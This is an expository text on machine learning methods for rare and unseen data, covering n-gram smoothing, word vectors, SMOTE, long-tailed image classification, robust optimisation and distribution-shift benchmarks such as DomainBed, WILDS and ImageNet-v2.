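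If "rusty bucket handle" never appears in the training text, the model scores "handle" by how often it follows "bucket", times 0.4. If "bucket handle" never appears either, the score is 0.4 × 0.4 times the overall frequency of "handle". Brants and colleagues called the method Stupid Backoff because at first they didn't think anything so simple could work.

The scores are not probabilities, because they are not normalized to add up to one. A translation system can still use them, since it only has to rank candidate sentences. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) explain in a patent application, also titled *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, that computing the scores directly from relative frequencies, without normalizing them, makes it easier to divide the work among many computers.

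Brants and colleagues found that the quality of Stupid Backoff approached that of Kneser-Ney as the training text grew. This is probably because a larger corpus contains more of the sequences that a translation system needs, so the model falls back on shorter ones less often and the details of the fallback matter less. The result was an early example of the preference for scale that later spread through the field. Stupid Backoff may still have handled unseen sequences less well than Kneser-Ney, since an overall translation score may not reveal a difference on the sequences that are still missing.

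Many sequences would still be missing. Chen and Goodman's vocabulary for news text had 65,173 words, which allows about 277 trillion three-word sequences. Even if no sequence repeated, two trillion words of text would contain only about 0.7% of them. Most of the rest are nonsense that nobody will ever write, but counting whole sequences gives them the same zero as the sensible ones that nobody has written yet.

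### Evidence from similar words

An n-gram model treats "bucket" and "pail" as unrelated symbols, so even a thousand sentences about rusty pails do not raise the probability of "rusty bucket". More text helps only if it contains the missing sequence or part of it.

Researchers had already tried to pool evidence across words. In 1992, Brown and colleagues grouped words into classes so that a model could learn which classes tend to follow each other. Chen and Goodman left such methods out of their comparison because they change the model itself, not just how it estimates probabilities. Classes capture similarity only coarsely, since each word either belongs to a class or doesn't, while words resemble each other in some respects and differ in others.

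In 2003, Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network that represented each word by a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors start out random. To predict the next word, the network combines the vectors of the preceding words and computes a score for every word in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores s into probabilities:

P(w | context) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(w′))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An exponential is always positive, so no word gets a probability of zero. Training adjusts the vectors and the rest of the network together to make the words in the training text more probable. "Bucket" and "pail" both appear after "carried a" and before "of water", so the network can predict both words better if their vectors are similar.

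A simplified example shows how this helps with a pair that never occurred. Suppose the training text contains "rusty pail" but neither "rusty bucket" nor "rusty idea". Training has given "pail" the vector (0.8, 0.2), "bucket" (0.9, 0.1) and "idea" (−0.7, 0.6), and the context "rusty" produces the vector (1, −0.5). If a word's score is the sum of the products of matching numbers in its vector and the context's, "pail" scores 0.7, "bucket" 0.85 and "idea" −1.0. With only these three words in the vocabulary, the model would give "bucket" a probability of 50% and "idea" 8%, even though neither word followed "rusty" in the training text.

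Smoothing lacked this. Kneser-Ney would favour "idea" if it had appeared after more distinct words, whatever those words were. With shared vectors, every sentence containing a common word also provides some evidence about rarer words used in similar ways, so more text can help with sequences that it does not contain.

Neural language models eventually replaced n-gram models in translation and speech recognition. Word vectors accounted for only part of the improvement, because the later networks also used much longer contexts and far more computation and text. Larger corpora and shared representations together helped more with unseen sequences than further refinements to smoothing had.

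Rare words are also a problem for vectors. If a word appears only once in the training text, its vector gets very few adjustments and stays close to its random starting point. Similarity between words helps only with properties that similar words share. If a person's name appears once, the model can learn from other names that a verb is likely to follow, but it cannot learn that person's birthday from other people's birthdays. Current language models still make errors on facts that appeared only once in training.

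## Rare classes: resampling, reweighting and worst-group training

Smoothing moved probability from word sequences that appeared in the training data to ones that did not. Classification researchers tried something similar with training examples, keeping the same data but making the rare classes count for more. In fraud detection, for instance, honest transactions often outnumber fraudulent ones by about 100 to 1, so training on the average loss gives the frauds about 1% of the total weight.

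### SMOTE and synthetic examples

The simplest way to give a rare class more weight is to copy its examples. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues explained in *SMOTE* (2002) why this does little for a decision tree. The tree can fit the copies by drawing a tight boundary around each original point, which produces very narrow rules like those Holte and colleagues had studied. In fraud detection, for example, the tree would still classify a new fraud just outside the boundary as legitimate.

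SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates new examples between the existing ones. For a rare example xᵢ, it finds the five most similar examples of the same class, picks one of them at random, xⱼ, and places a new point somewhere on the line between the two:

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If xᵢ = (6, 4) and xⱼ = (4, 3), the difference is (−2, −1), and a λ of 0.3 gives the new example (5.4, 3.7). With new points spread along the lines between examples, the tree forms one larger region for the rare class instead of several tiny ones.

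Chawla and colleagues combined SMOTE with random removal of common-class examples, and compared this with removal alone. Their mammogram dataset contained 260 calcifications among 11,183 samples, so a program that never predicted a calcification would be 97.7% accurate. Adding SMOTE raised the AUC of C4.5 on this dataset from 0.926 to 0.933. The best SMOTE setting beat removal alone on all eight datasets for which they list AUCs, but always by less than 0.01. On a dataset of oil slicks, four of the five SMOTE settings did worse than removal alone, and the fifth did better by 0.001.

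Picking the best setting by its test score flatters a method, as it did for Ting's combined rule learner in 1994. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, measured how much this matters on 73 datasets. When they chose settings on the test data, SMOTE and three related methods looked considerably better than no balancing. When they chose settings on separate data, balancing still helped simpler classifiers such as single decision trees. It did not help XGBoost or CatBoost, two programs that combine many trees, and these gave better predictions without balancing than the simpler classifiers gave with it. (A third program of this type, LightGBM, did benefit.)

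A large part of SMOTE's apparent gain comes from a change in the decision threshold. Suppose a fraud detector estimates probabilities correctly and flags a transaction when the chance of fraud exceeds 50%. If frauds are 1 in 101, few transactions reach that level. Training on balanced data multiplies the odds of fraud by 100, so a transaction with a true 2% chance of fraud gets an estimate of about 67%, and the detector flags it. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 1% flags the same transactions without any new examples. For strong classifiers, Elor and Averbuch-Elor found that balancing the data and adjusting the threshold gave similar results.

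In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in their own benchmark. SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of comparisons by a measure that depends on the threshold, but in only 49.7% by AUC, which is independent of the threshold. The inflated probabilities also do harm when someone needs the probability itself. The paper reports that medical models trained on rebalanced data overestimated patients' risks, and that recalibrating the models afterwards did not always fix this.

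SMOTE can still help. In a benchmark by Kovács on 104 datasets, described by Intharah and colleagues, it raised the average AUC of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) found that rebalancing also improved predictions on extremely imbalanced data, although doing nothing was competitive on most datasets. It also proved that, with SMOTE's default of five nearest neighbours, the new points tend toward copies of the originals as the rare class grows, because each example's neighbours get closer to it. When the class is small, the neighbours may be far apart, and a point between two real frauds may not be a plausible fraud.

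### Weights and margins in neural networks

Image classifiers often have hundreds or thousands of classes, most of them rare. Researchers built benchmarks with this imbalance by removing images from balanced collections. ImageNet-LT has 115,800 photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1,280 images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. CIFAR-100-LT has the same kind of imbalance, with small images in 100 classes. iNaturalist, a collection of 437,500 photographs of 8,142 species, is naturally long-tailed. The test sets have the same number of images in each class, so an error on a rare class lowers accuracy as much as an error on a common one.

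The obvious way to reweight is to give each image a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of training images in its class, so that every class has the same total weight. The smallest class in ImageNet-LT has only five images, and each then counts 256 times as much as an image from the largest class. Anything odd about those five images therefore has a large effect on training.

This can make the model worse. Samuel and Chechik (2021), in *Distributional Robustness Loss for Long-tail Learning*, list results for CIFAR-100-LT at two levels of imbalance:

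| Largest class relative to smallest | Plain training | Reweighting | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 55.7% | 57.1% | 55.1% |
| 100 times | 38.3% | 34.0% | 33.4% |

A gentler scheme starts from the idea that the thousandth photograph of a cow adds less than the first. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, suppose that a class contains N distinct prototypes, and that each new image may overlap with what earlier images already covered. The expected coverage after n images, which they call the effective number, is

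E(n) = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), with β = (N − 1)/N

The effective number of n images, E(n), is a sum in which the first image contributes 1, the second β, the third β², and so on. Here β = (N − 1)/N, where N is the assumed number of distinct examples in the class. The loss weights each class by 1/E(n) instead of 1/n. If N is 1,000, the effective number is 4.99 for five images and about 722 for 1,280 images, so the largest ratio of weights on ImageNet-LT falls from 256 to about 145. At N = 1 all images have equal weight, and as N grows the class weights approach 1/n. Nobody knows the true N of a class, so the developer has to tune β.

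Cao and colleagues took a different approach in 2019 with a margin loss called LDAM. Ordinary training asks the network to score the correct class above the others. A margin loss asks for a lead of at least a certain size, which keeps the boundary between two classes away from the training examples. According to *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023), they proved that the margin should shrink with the fourth root of a class's frequency:

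margin = C / n^(1/4)

The developer chooses the constant C. The largest class in ImageNet-LT has 1,280 images, 256 times as many as the smallest, which has 5. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the smallest class gets a margin four times as wide as the largest. When a class has few examples, new members are more likely to land some distance from the known ones, and the wider margin leaves room for them.

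Samuel and Chechik report that on CIFAR-100-LT with 100-fold imbalance, LDAM raised accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 training images from 7.4% to 19.8%. Accuracy on classes with more than 100 images fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and overall accuracy rose by only 1.3 points.

### Training the features and the classifier separately

Most layers of an image network turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features, which might respond to fur, feathers or stripes. The last layer, the classifier, combines the features into a score for each class. All the methods described so far change the feature layers and the classifier at once, so it is hard to tell which needed the change.

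Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained the two parts in separate stages. They first trained the whole network in the ordinary way, with every image counting equally. Then they kept the features fixed and retrained only the classifier, drawing each class equally often. They also tried a shortcut that needs no second round of training. The classifier has a vector of weights w for each class, and these vectors tend to be longer for frequent classes, which raises their scores. Dividing each vector by a power of its length reduces that advantage:

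w_new = w / ‖w‖^τ

At τ = 0 nothing changes, and at τ = 1 all the vectors have the same length.

Ordinary sampling produced the best features, which surprised researchers, who had been trying to balance the whole of training. Samuel and Chechik later compared the combinations on CIFAR-100-LT. Ordinary training of both the features and the classifier scored 38.5%, rebalancing only the classifier scored 41.2%, and rebalancing both scored 37.6%. A likely reason is that features such as fur and stripes are useful for many classes, so a network learns them better from thousands of varied images than from a few images repeated many times.

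But ordinary features also describe rare classes less well than frequent ones. Samuel and Chechik tested the features without the trained classifier, by assigning each image to the class whose average features were closest. Rare classes did substantially worse than frequent ones at every layer they tried, including an early one. So a rebalanced classifier recovers some of the lost accuracy, but it still relies on these weaker features.

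### Logit adjustment

If only the classifier needs correcting, it may be possible to calculate the correction instead of training it. Menon and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called logit adjustment, in work published in 2021. (A logit is the score that a network gives a class before converting the scores to probabilities.)

By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given an image x in the training data is

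P_train(y | x) = P(x | y) × P_train(y) / P_train(x)

P(x | y) describes what members of the class look like, and P_train(y) is the share of training images in the class. Now suppose that all K classes are equally common, but that the members of each class look the same as before:

P_bal(y | x) = P(x | y) × (1/K) / P_bal(x)

Dividing the second equation by the first, and dropping the factors that are the same for every class, leaves

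P_bal(y | x) ∝ P_train(y | x) / P_train(y)

The logit f(y) equals log P_train(y | x) plus a constant that is the same for all classes, provided that the network's probabilities are right. Taking logarithms therefore gives the rule

f_adjusted(y) = f(y) − log P_train(y)

Developers can multiply the last term by a factor τ to tune the strength of the correction. They can also apply the correction during training, by adding log P_train(y) to each logit inside the loss. The network then learns logits that are balanced without the added term.

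*Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) used logit adjustment in a contest where the most common species had 6,472 images and the rarest had 5. Suppose a network has narrowed a photograph down to those two species and gives the common one a probability of 99.8%. Dividing each probability by its class's number of images gives 0.998/6,472 for the common snake and 0.002/5 for the rare one. After rescaling so that the two values sum to 1, the rare snake has a probability of 72%.

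If the rare snake is just as rare among later photographs, the original 99.8% was correct and the adjustment will lower overall accuracy. The adjustment instead optimises the average of the per-class accuracies, which the benchmarks measure. This makes sense if missing the rare snake is much worse than a false alarm.

The network in this example also has to be precise enough to tell a probability of 0.05% from one of 0.2%, because the prediction changes when the rare snake's original probability crosses 0.08%. The method requires outputs that match the true training probabilities, which *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes as unattainable in practice. The derivation also assumes that P(x | y) is the same in training and testing. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that a network trained on a handful of images of a class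 will not generalise well to the rest of it, which breaks the assumption for the classes the method is meant to help.

### What the frequent classes lose

The overall score on a balanced test hides where the gains come from. Samuel and Chechik break down the results on ImageNet-LT by the number of training images in each class:

| Method | Frequent (over 100) | Medium (20 to 100) | Rare (under 20) | All classes |
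|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 64.0% | 38.8% | 5.8% | 41.6% |
| Rescaled classifier (Kang and colleagues) | 56.6% | 44.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| Samuel and Chechik's method | 64.0% | 49.8% | 33.1% | 53.5% |

(The 38.8% looks like a misprint. The benchmark has 385 frequent, 479 medium and 136 rare classes, so the overall score of 41.6% implies about 34%.)

Rescaling the classifier made accuracy on rare classes almost five times as high but lowered accuracy on frequent classes by 7.4 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often each class appears in use. Rare classes make up at most about 2% of the training images. If later images came in the same proportions, the gain on rare classes would add no more than half a point to overall accuracy, while the loss on frequent classes would subtract at least four points. The gain on medium classes might offset the remaining loss.

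Accuracy on frequent classes doesn't always have to fall. Samuel and Chechik's own method kept it at 64.0%. The method trains the features so that images lie close to the average position of their class, and it accounts for the uncertainty of an average taken over only a few images. Without this adjustment, it scored 48.1% overall and 61.0% on frequent classes. Better features can therefore reduce the trade-off that comes from moving the classifier's boundaries, but the model still misclassified two out of three images from rare classes.

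On iNaturalist the same method scored 69.7%, barely ahead of the rescaled classifier at 69.5%, while plain training scored 61.7%. Progress there seems to have been slow in general. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) lists two methods from Kang and colleagues at 71.2% and 72.0%, and four methods published in 2021 and 2022 at between 68.5% and 71.5%. The ImageNet-LT scores it lists rise more, from 49.6% for a method published in 2020 to 57.8% for one published in 2022. These are overall scores, and differences in network and training length may account for part of the gap.

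### Minimising the loss on the worst-off share

Class weights don't help when the rare inputs are a subpopulation inside a common class and nobody has labelled them. Distributionally robust optimisation tries to protect such groups without knowing what they are. Instead of the average loss under the training distribution P, it minimises the highest expected loss under any distribution Q that is close enough to P:

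minimise over θ: max over Q near P of E_Q[loss(θ)]

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that this amounts to giving more weight to inputs with high losses. In one version, the objective is simply the average loss on the worst-off share α of the data. Finance uses the same quantity, the conditional value at risk:

CVaR_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) × E[max(loss − η, 0)] }

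Only losses above the cut-off η count in the second term. Suppose that eight out of ten examples have a loss of 0.1, one has a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3, for an average of 0.48. If α is 20%, the worst-off share is the last two examples, whose average loss is 2. With η = 1, the formula gives the same result, 1 + 5 × (2/10) = 2. A low value of CVaR_α guarantees a low average loss for every subpopulation that makes up at least α of the data, whether or not anyone has identified it.

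Duchi and Namkoong tested the approach on artificial data in which 5% of inputs follow a different rule. Each input consists of five numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the output is a fixed weighted sum of them plus a little noise. For the 5% of inputs whose first number exceeds 1.645, that number is also added to the output. They trained linear models on 2,000 examples, about 100 of which followed this second rule.

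A linear model must use one coefficient for x₁ everywhere, so it cannot follow both rules. The correct extra coefficient is 0 for the common inputs and 1 for the rare ones. Average-loss training settles on about 0.22. Duchi and Namkoong give 0.5 as the fully robust choice. They show their results only as plots, but the expected losses follow from the set-up if one ignores the noise:

| Extra coefficient on x₁ | Loss on common inputs | Loss on rare inputs | Average loss |
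|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (average-loss training) | 0.02 | 1.34 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 (fully robust) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

The robust model cuts the loss on rare inputs by more than half and raises the loss on common inputs fivefold. Their simulations also showed lower losses in the tail and slightly higher losses on average. No choice of weights can do much better here, because a model of this form can't fit both kinds of input. A model that could switch rules at 1.645 would fit both.

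The method also gives extra weight to mislabelled examples, because their losses are high too. *GradTail*, by Chen, Casser and colleagues (2022) at the self-driving company Waymo, tries to tell rare examples from noisy ones by the direction in which each example pushes the model's parameters. If an example pushes against the average direction, it may be noise. If it pushes roughly at right angles, the model can probably learn it without getting worse on the rest, so GradTail gives it more weight. On the full ImageNet dataset, this raised accuracy from 76.8% to 77.2%, while a standard method that favours high-loss examples lowered it to 76.2%. In a test with 10,000 points of one class and 400 of another, GradTail improved the average of the two classes' accuracies but lowered total accuracy.

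### When the network fits every example

If a developer does know the groups, there is a more direct objective. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues studied in 2020, minimises the average loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of E[loss(θ) | g]

One test of group DRO was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where most waterbirds appeared in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. An ordinary network relies partly on the background, so it often fails on the rare waterbird on land. Group DRO treats each combination of bird and background as a group, so someone has to label the background of every training image, and the method does not protect groups that nobody thought to define.

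Sagawa and colleagues also found that group DRO did little for a large network trained in the usual way. Such a network can fit every training image, including the few waterbirds on land, so the training loss is close to zero in all groups, which leaves group DRO little to improve. The network's failures appear only on new images. Sagawa and colleagues got large gains in worst-group accuracy by adding a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights, or by stopping training early. Both keep the network from fitting every example, so the rare group's training loss stays high enough to affect what the network learns.

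Class weights have the same weakness. In 2019 Byrd and Lipton found that weighting examples very differently affected networks early in training but had less and less effect as training continued. If the loss on every example is zero, multiplying some of the losses by 256 changes nothing. The losses used in practice never reach exactly zero, but for a simple linear classifier on separable data, long training leads to the same boundary whatever the weights are. They also found that some kinds of regularisation restored part of the effect.

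A network can fit its training data well and still be less robust on rare classes than on frequent ones. In *Orthogonal Uncertainty Representation of Data Manifold for Robust Long-Tailed Learning*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on ten classes, the largest of which had 200 times as many images as the smallest. The network classified the training images of both rare and frequent classes with high accuracy. When they gradually distorted the features of those images, accuracy fell earlier and faster on the rare classes.

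### Five examples are still five examples

Suppose a training set has only five photographs of a rare snake, all taken on gravel in daylight. Giving each one a weight of 1,000 has the same effect on the loss as including 1,000 copies of it. The training set still has no photographs of the snake in grass, coiled up, or as a juvenile with different markings.

If a feature varies within a class with standard deviation σ, its average over n independent examples has a typical error of σ/√n. That is 0.45σ for five examples and 0.03σ for 1,280. Weighting each of the five images by 256 gives the class the influence of 1,280 images, but the error is still 0.45σ. The extra weight can correct a bias against the class, but it adds no information about examples outside those five.

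That information has to come from another source. In 2025 and 2026, most work on long-tailed recognition started with a pretrained model, often one trained on captioned images from the web, and adapted it to the benchmark. This adaptation can harm rare classes. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* argues that heavy fine-tuning, which changes a large part of the pretrained model, hurts performance. When a class has only five images, the model can easily lose general features that would have helped and learn incidental details of those images instead.

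It is hard to say how much of the recent gain comes from pretraining and how much from rebalancing. A fair comparison would test the pretrained model before adaptation, with ordinary fine-tuning, and with rebalancing, and would also train the same network from scratch. Even then, "frequent" and "rare" would describe only the benchmark's own training set. A species with five images in iNaturalist may have thousands on the web, in which case it is not rare for the pretrained model. Pretraining helps much less with species that are also rare on the web.

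## Images from new settings: robustness benchmarks and larger datasets

Reweighting cannot supply images from settings missing from the training set. The camera-trap classifier described earlier lost nearly half its accuracy on photographs from another collection. Computer vision researchers tried for years to solve this problem with special training methods. Larger and more varied training sets eventually helped far more, and researchers have disagreed about why.

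### Features that hold in every setting

Researchers call each setting, such as one hospital or one country, a domain or an environment. In domain generalisation, a model is trained on data from several settings and must then work in a new one. The developer has no data from the new setting, not even unlabelled images. Many methods therefore look for features that predict the answer equally well in all the training settings, in the hope that these features will do the same in the new one.

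*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a network can get a low training error by labelling green pictures "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then mislabels a cow on a sandy beach. But the link between cows and grass varies from place to place. Perhaps 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, while the shape of a cow is the same in both. Developers usually pool and shuffle their data, which discards this information.

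Invariant risk minimisation keeps the settings separate. It divides the network into features Φ and a classifier w that uses them. If Rₑ is the average loss in setting e, the objective is

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ)
subject to: w is the best classifier for the features Φ in every training setting e

To test the method, Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset called Colored MNIST from images of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of a digit predicts its label 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training setting, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test setting.

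Colour predicts the label better than shape in training, but it fails the condition. The chance that a red digit is labelled 1 is 80% in one training setting and 90% in the other, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. The best shape-based classifier gives its predicted label a 75% chance in both.

Enforcing the condition exactly is too hard, because every change to the features would require finding the best classifier for each setting again. The practical version uses a penalty instead:

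minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ produces the prediction, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The slope is zero if making the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that setting. A colour-based model trained on equal amounts of data from both settings would be 85% confident, which is too high for one setting and too low for the other, so both settings add to the penalty. The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty.

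A model trained to minimise average loss scored 87.4% in the training settings but 17.1% in the test setting, because it relied on colour. A model trained with invariant risk minimisation scored 70.8% in the training settings and 66.9% in the test setting. A model that saw only grey images, and so could not use colour, scored 73.0% in the test setting.

This is a large gain, but the dataset has exactly the structure that the method assumes. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee only for linear models, and the guarantee requires more training settings for larger models. In their experiments, two or three settings were enough.

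Later analyses found problems with the method. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a model that incurs almost no penalty because it uses the right features on nearly all the training data, but behaves like a model from average-loss training on other inputs. If the new setting is far enough from the training settings, most of its inputs are among these others, and the method does no better than average-loss training. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, the practical version can also miss the right features on very simple problems and then do worse in new settings than average-loss training.

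The method also requires someone to divide the training data into settings. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a 2022 method, ZIN, that learns this division from additional information about each example.

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had developed dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them on different datasets and tuned them in different ways. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets and shared code, and used it to compare nine methods under equal conditions.

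Tuning is particularly difficult in domain generalisation because there is no held-out data resembling the test data. Every method has values that a developer must choose, such as λ, and developers usually pick those that do best on such data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore tried three ways of tuning. The first used held-out images from the training settings, and the second left out each training setting in turn and scored the model on it. The third used images from the test setting, which would be cheating in a real comparison but shows how much a better way of tuning might help.

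For each dataset, they hid one setting, trained on the others, and then repeated this with a different setting hidden. They tried 20 random configurations per method and ran the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. These are the average accuracies in the hidden settings for five of the nine methods:

| Method | Tuned on images from the training settings | Tuned by leaving out one training setting | Tuned on the test setting |
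|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

CORAL and MMD train the features to have similar distributions in every setting. This can make the features worse if one country's photographs contain more cows than another's, because features that identify cows should then be distributed differently in the two. No method beat average-loss training by more than a point under any form of tuning, and most differences were smaller.

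The results on Colored MNIST help explain why invariant risk minimisation had looked so much better in its original test. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned both methods on images from the test setting, it averaged 70.2% accuracy across the three settings, compared with 58.5% for average-loss training. When they tuned on images from the training settings, it averaged 51.8%, compared with 52.0%. The method can find features that carry over to a new setting, but a developer who tunes on images from the training settings can't tell which configuration has found them, because configurations that rely on colour score better on those images.

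Average-loss training also beat the best published results on four datasets. On one dataset of household and office objects, it scored 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that the main reasons were a larger network, careful tuning and heavier data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images). The result shows that earlier studies had compared new methods with a weak version of average-loss training. It does not refute those studies, because, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted, other methods might also improve with the same changes.

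Average-loss training matched the special methods in new settings but still did not perform well. On a dataset of camera-trap photographs from several locations, average-loss training scored 47.2% and the best special method scored 49.3%.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests one reason the special methods lagged. Minimizing a penalty together with the ordinary training loss may leave that loss higher than necessary, which hurts accuracy everywhere. The paper proposes minimizing the penalty only among models that already have the lowest possible training loss.

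Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also questioned the task itself. Some of their datasets tested whether a network trained on photographs and other styles could recognise drawings, which were absent from its training data. They pointed out that in practice, someone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some for training.

### Shifts taken from real use

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with changes of setting that arise in real applications. In one, a model trained on tissue slides from some hospitals has to find tumours in slides from another. Others involve photos from new camera traps, product reviews by new users, and molecules with new structures.

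Several of the datasets test a different kind of shift, in which every group appears in the training data but some groups are rare. A model that classifies land use in satellite images was tested on both kinds of shift, because the test images came from later years than the training images and some regions had few training examples. Its accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

On all ten datasets, models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse in the new conditions than in the old ones, and existing methods for handling distribution shift did not close the gap. Koh and colleagues also cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on real satellite images. Success on artificial shifts is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in an application.

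But WILDS does not show how often a change of setting lowers accuracy, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets where it did. They also examined datasets where accuracy did not drop appreciably, including one on recognising objects from cars in different places and one on judging the sentiment of reviews by different users.

### Accuracy on a new copy of ImageNet

Even a small change in how researchers collect images can lower a classifier's accuracy. ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, was the main benchmark for image classifiers for most of the 2010s. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They used the same photo-sharing site, images from a similar period, and the same instructions for the workers who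 checked the labels. They then tested models from a decade of research.

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Prediction from a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for most models. Chance cannot explain the drop, because the random error on 10,000 images is only about one point. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against a more worrying explanation, that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the original test images. If that tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, since they were the product of the most tuning.

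Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, although they had tried to match the originals. When they built a test set from only the easiest images they had collected, the models scored almost the same as on the original. So the rise in accuracy over the decade was real, but even the best models were sensitive to small differences in how people select images.

The last column of the table comes from the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to their results:

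new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Researchers later found a similar pattern on other shifted test sets. Models with higher ordinary accuracy usually had higher accuracy under the shift too, so a gain on a shifted test set is easy to mistake for greater robustness. A training method that raises ordinary accuracy by three points will probably also raise accuracy on the shifted set by about three points, without making the model any less sensitive to the shift.

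Taori and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called effective robustness in 2020. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, write it as

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f))

The function β is the line fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. For a model that scores 75% on the original ImageNet test set, the line predicts about 63% on the new one. If the model actually scores 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

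Taori and others found that training on a random subset of the same dataset lowers both accuracies but keeps the model on the line. Collecting more images of the same kind should therefore raise accuracy in a new setting only as much as the line predicts.

Effective robustness can be misleading when models differ greatly in ordinary accuracy. If ResNet-152 guessed at random on 28% of images, its accuracy on the original test set would fall to AlexNet's 56.5%. On the new test set it would score about 48%, four points above AlexNet. The random guesses would make it look more robust for its level of accuracy, even though they would lower its accuracy on both test sets.

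### CLIP and its training data

For several years, researchers found no training technique that made models clearly more accurate on new test sets than their scores on the original ImageNet test set predicted. This was true of both the new ImageNet test set and ObjectNet, a collection of photos of household objects in unusual positions. Then in 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, whose accuracy fell only about 6 points from the original ImageNet test set to the new one, half the drop of most models trained on ImageNet. CLIP was also far more accurate than those models on drawings and other unfamiliar kinds of image.

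CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. One network turns each image into a vector, and another does the same for text. A contrastive loss brings the vectors of an image and its own caption closer together and pushes apart those of images and captions that don't match. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's vector with the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel", and picks the closest. It can do this without training on ImageNet's labels.

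CLIP differed from earlier models in so many ways that it was unclear which difference mattered for robustness. Fang and colleagues considered the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the captions, the text phrases used for classification, and the contrastive loss. They could rule out size because earlier evidence indicated that training on a random subset of a dataset does not change effective robustness.

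To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness (accuracy on shifted test sets beyond what accuracy on the standard test set predicts), well below CLIP's. Starting with CLIP's trained text network improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

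They also tried the reverse, training on more varied images with very little language. The dataset had about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. A network first learned features from the images alone, then trained as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets, while a CLIP model trained on the full dataset scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both were more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

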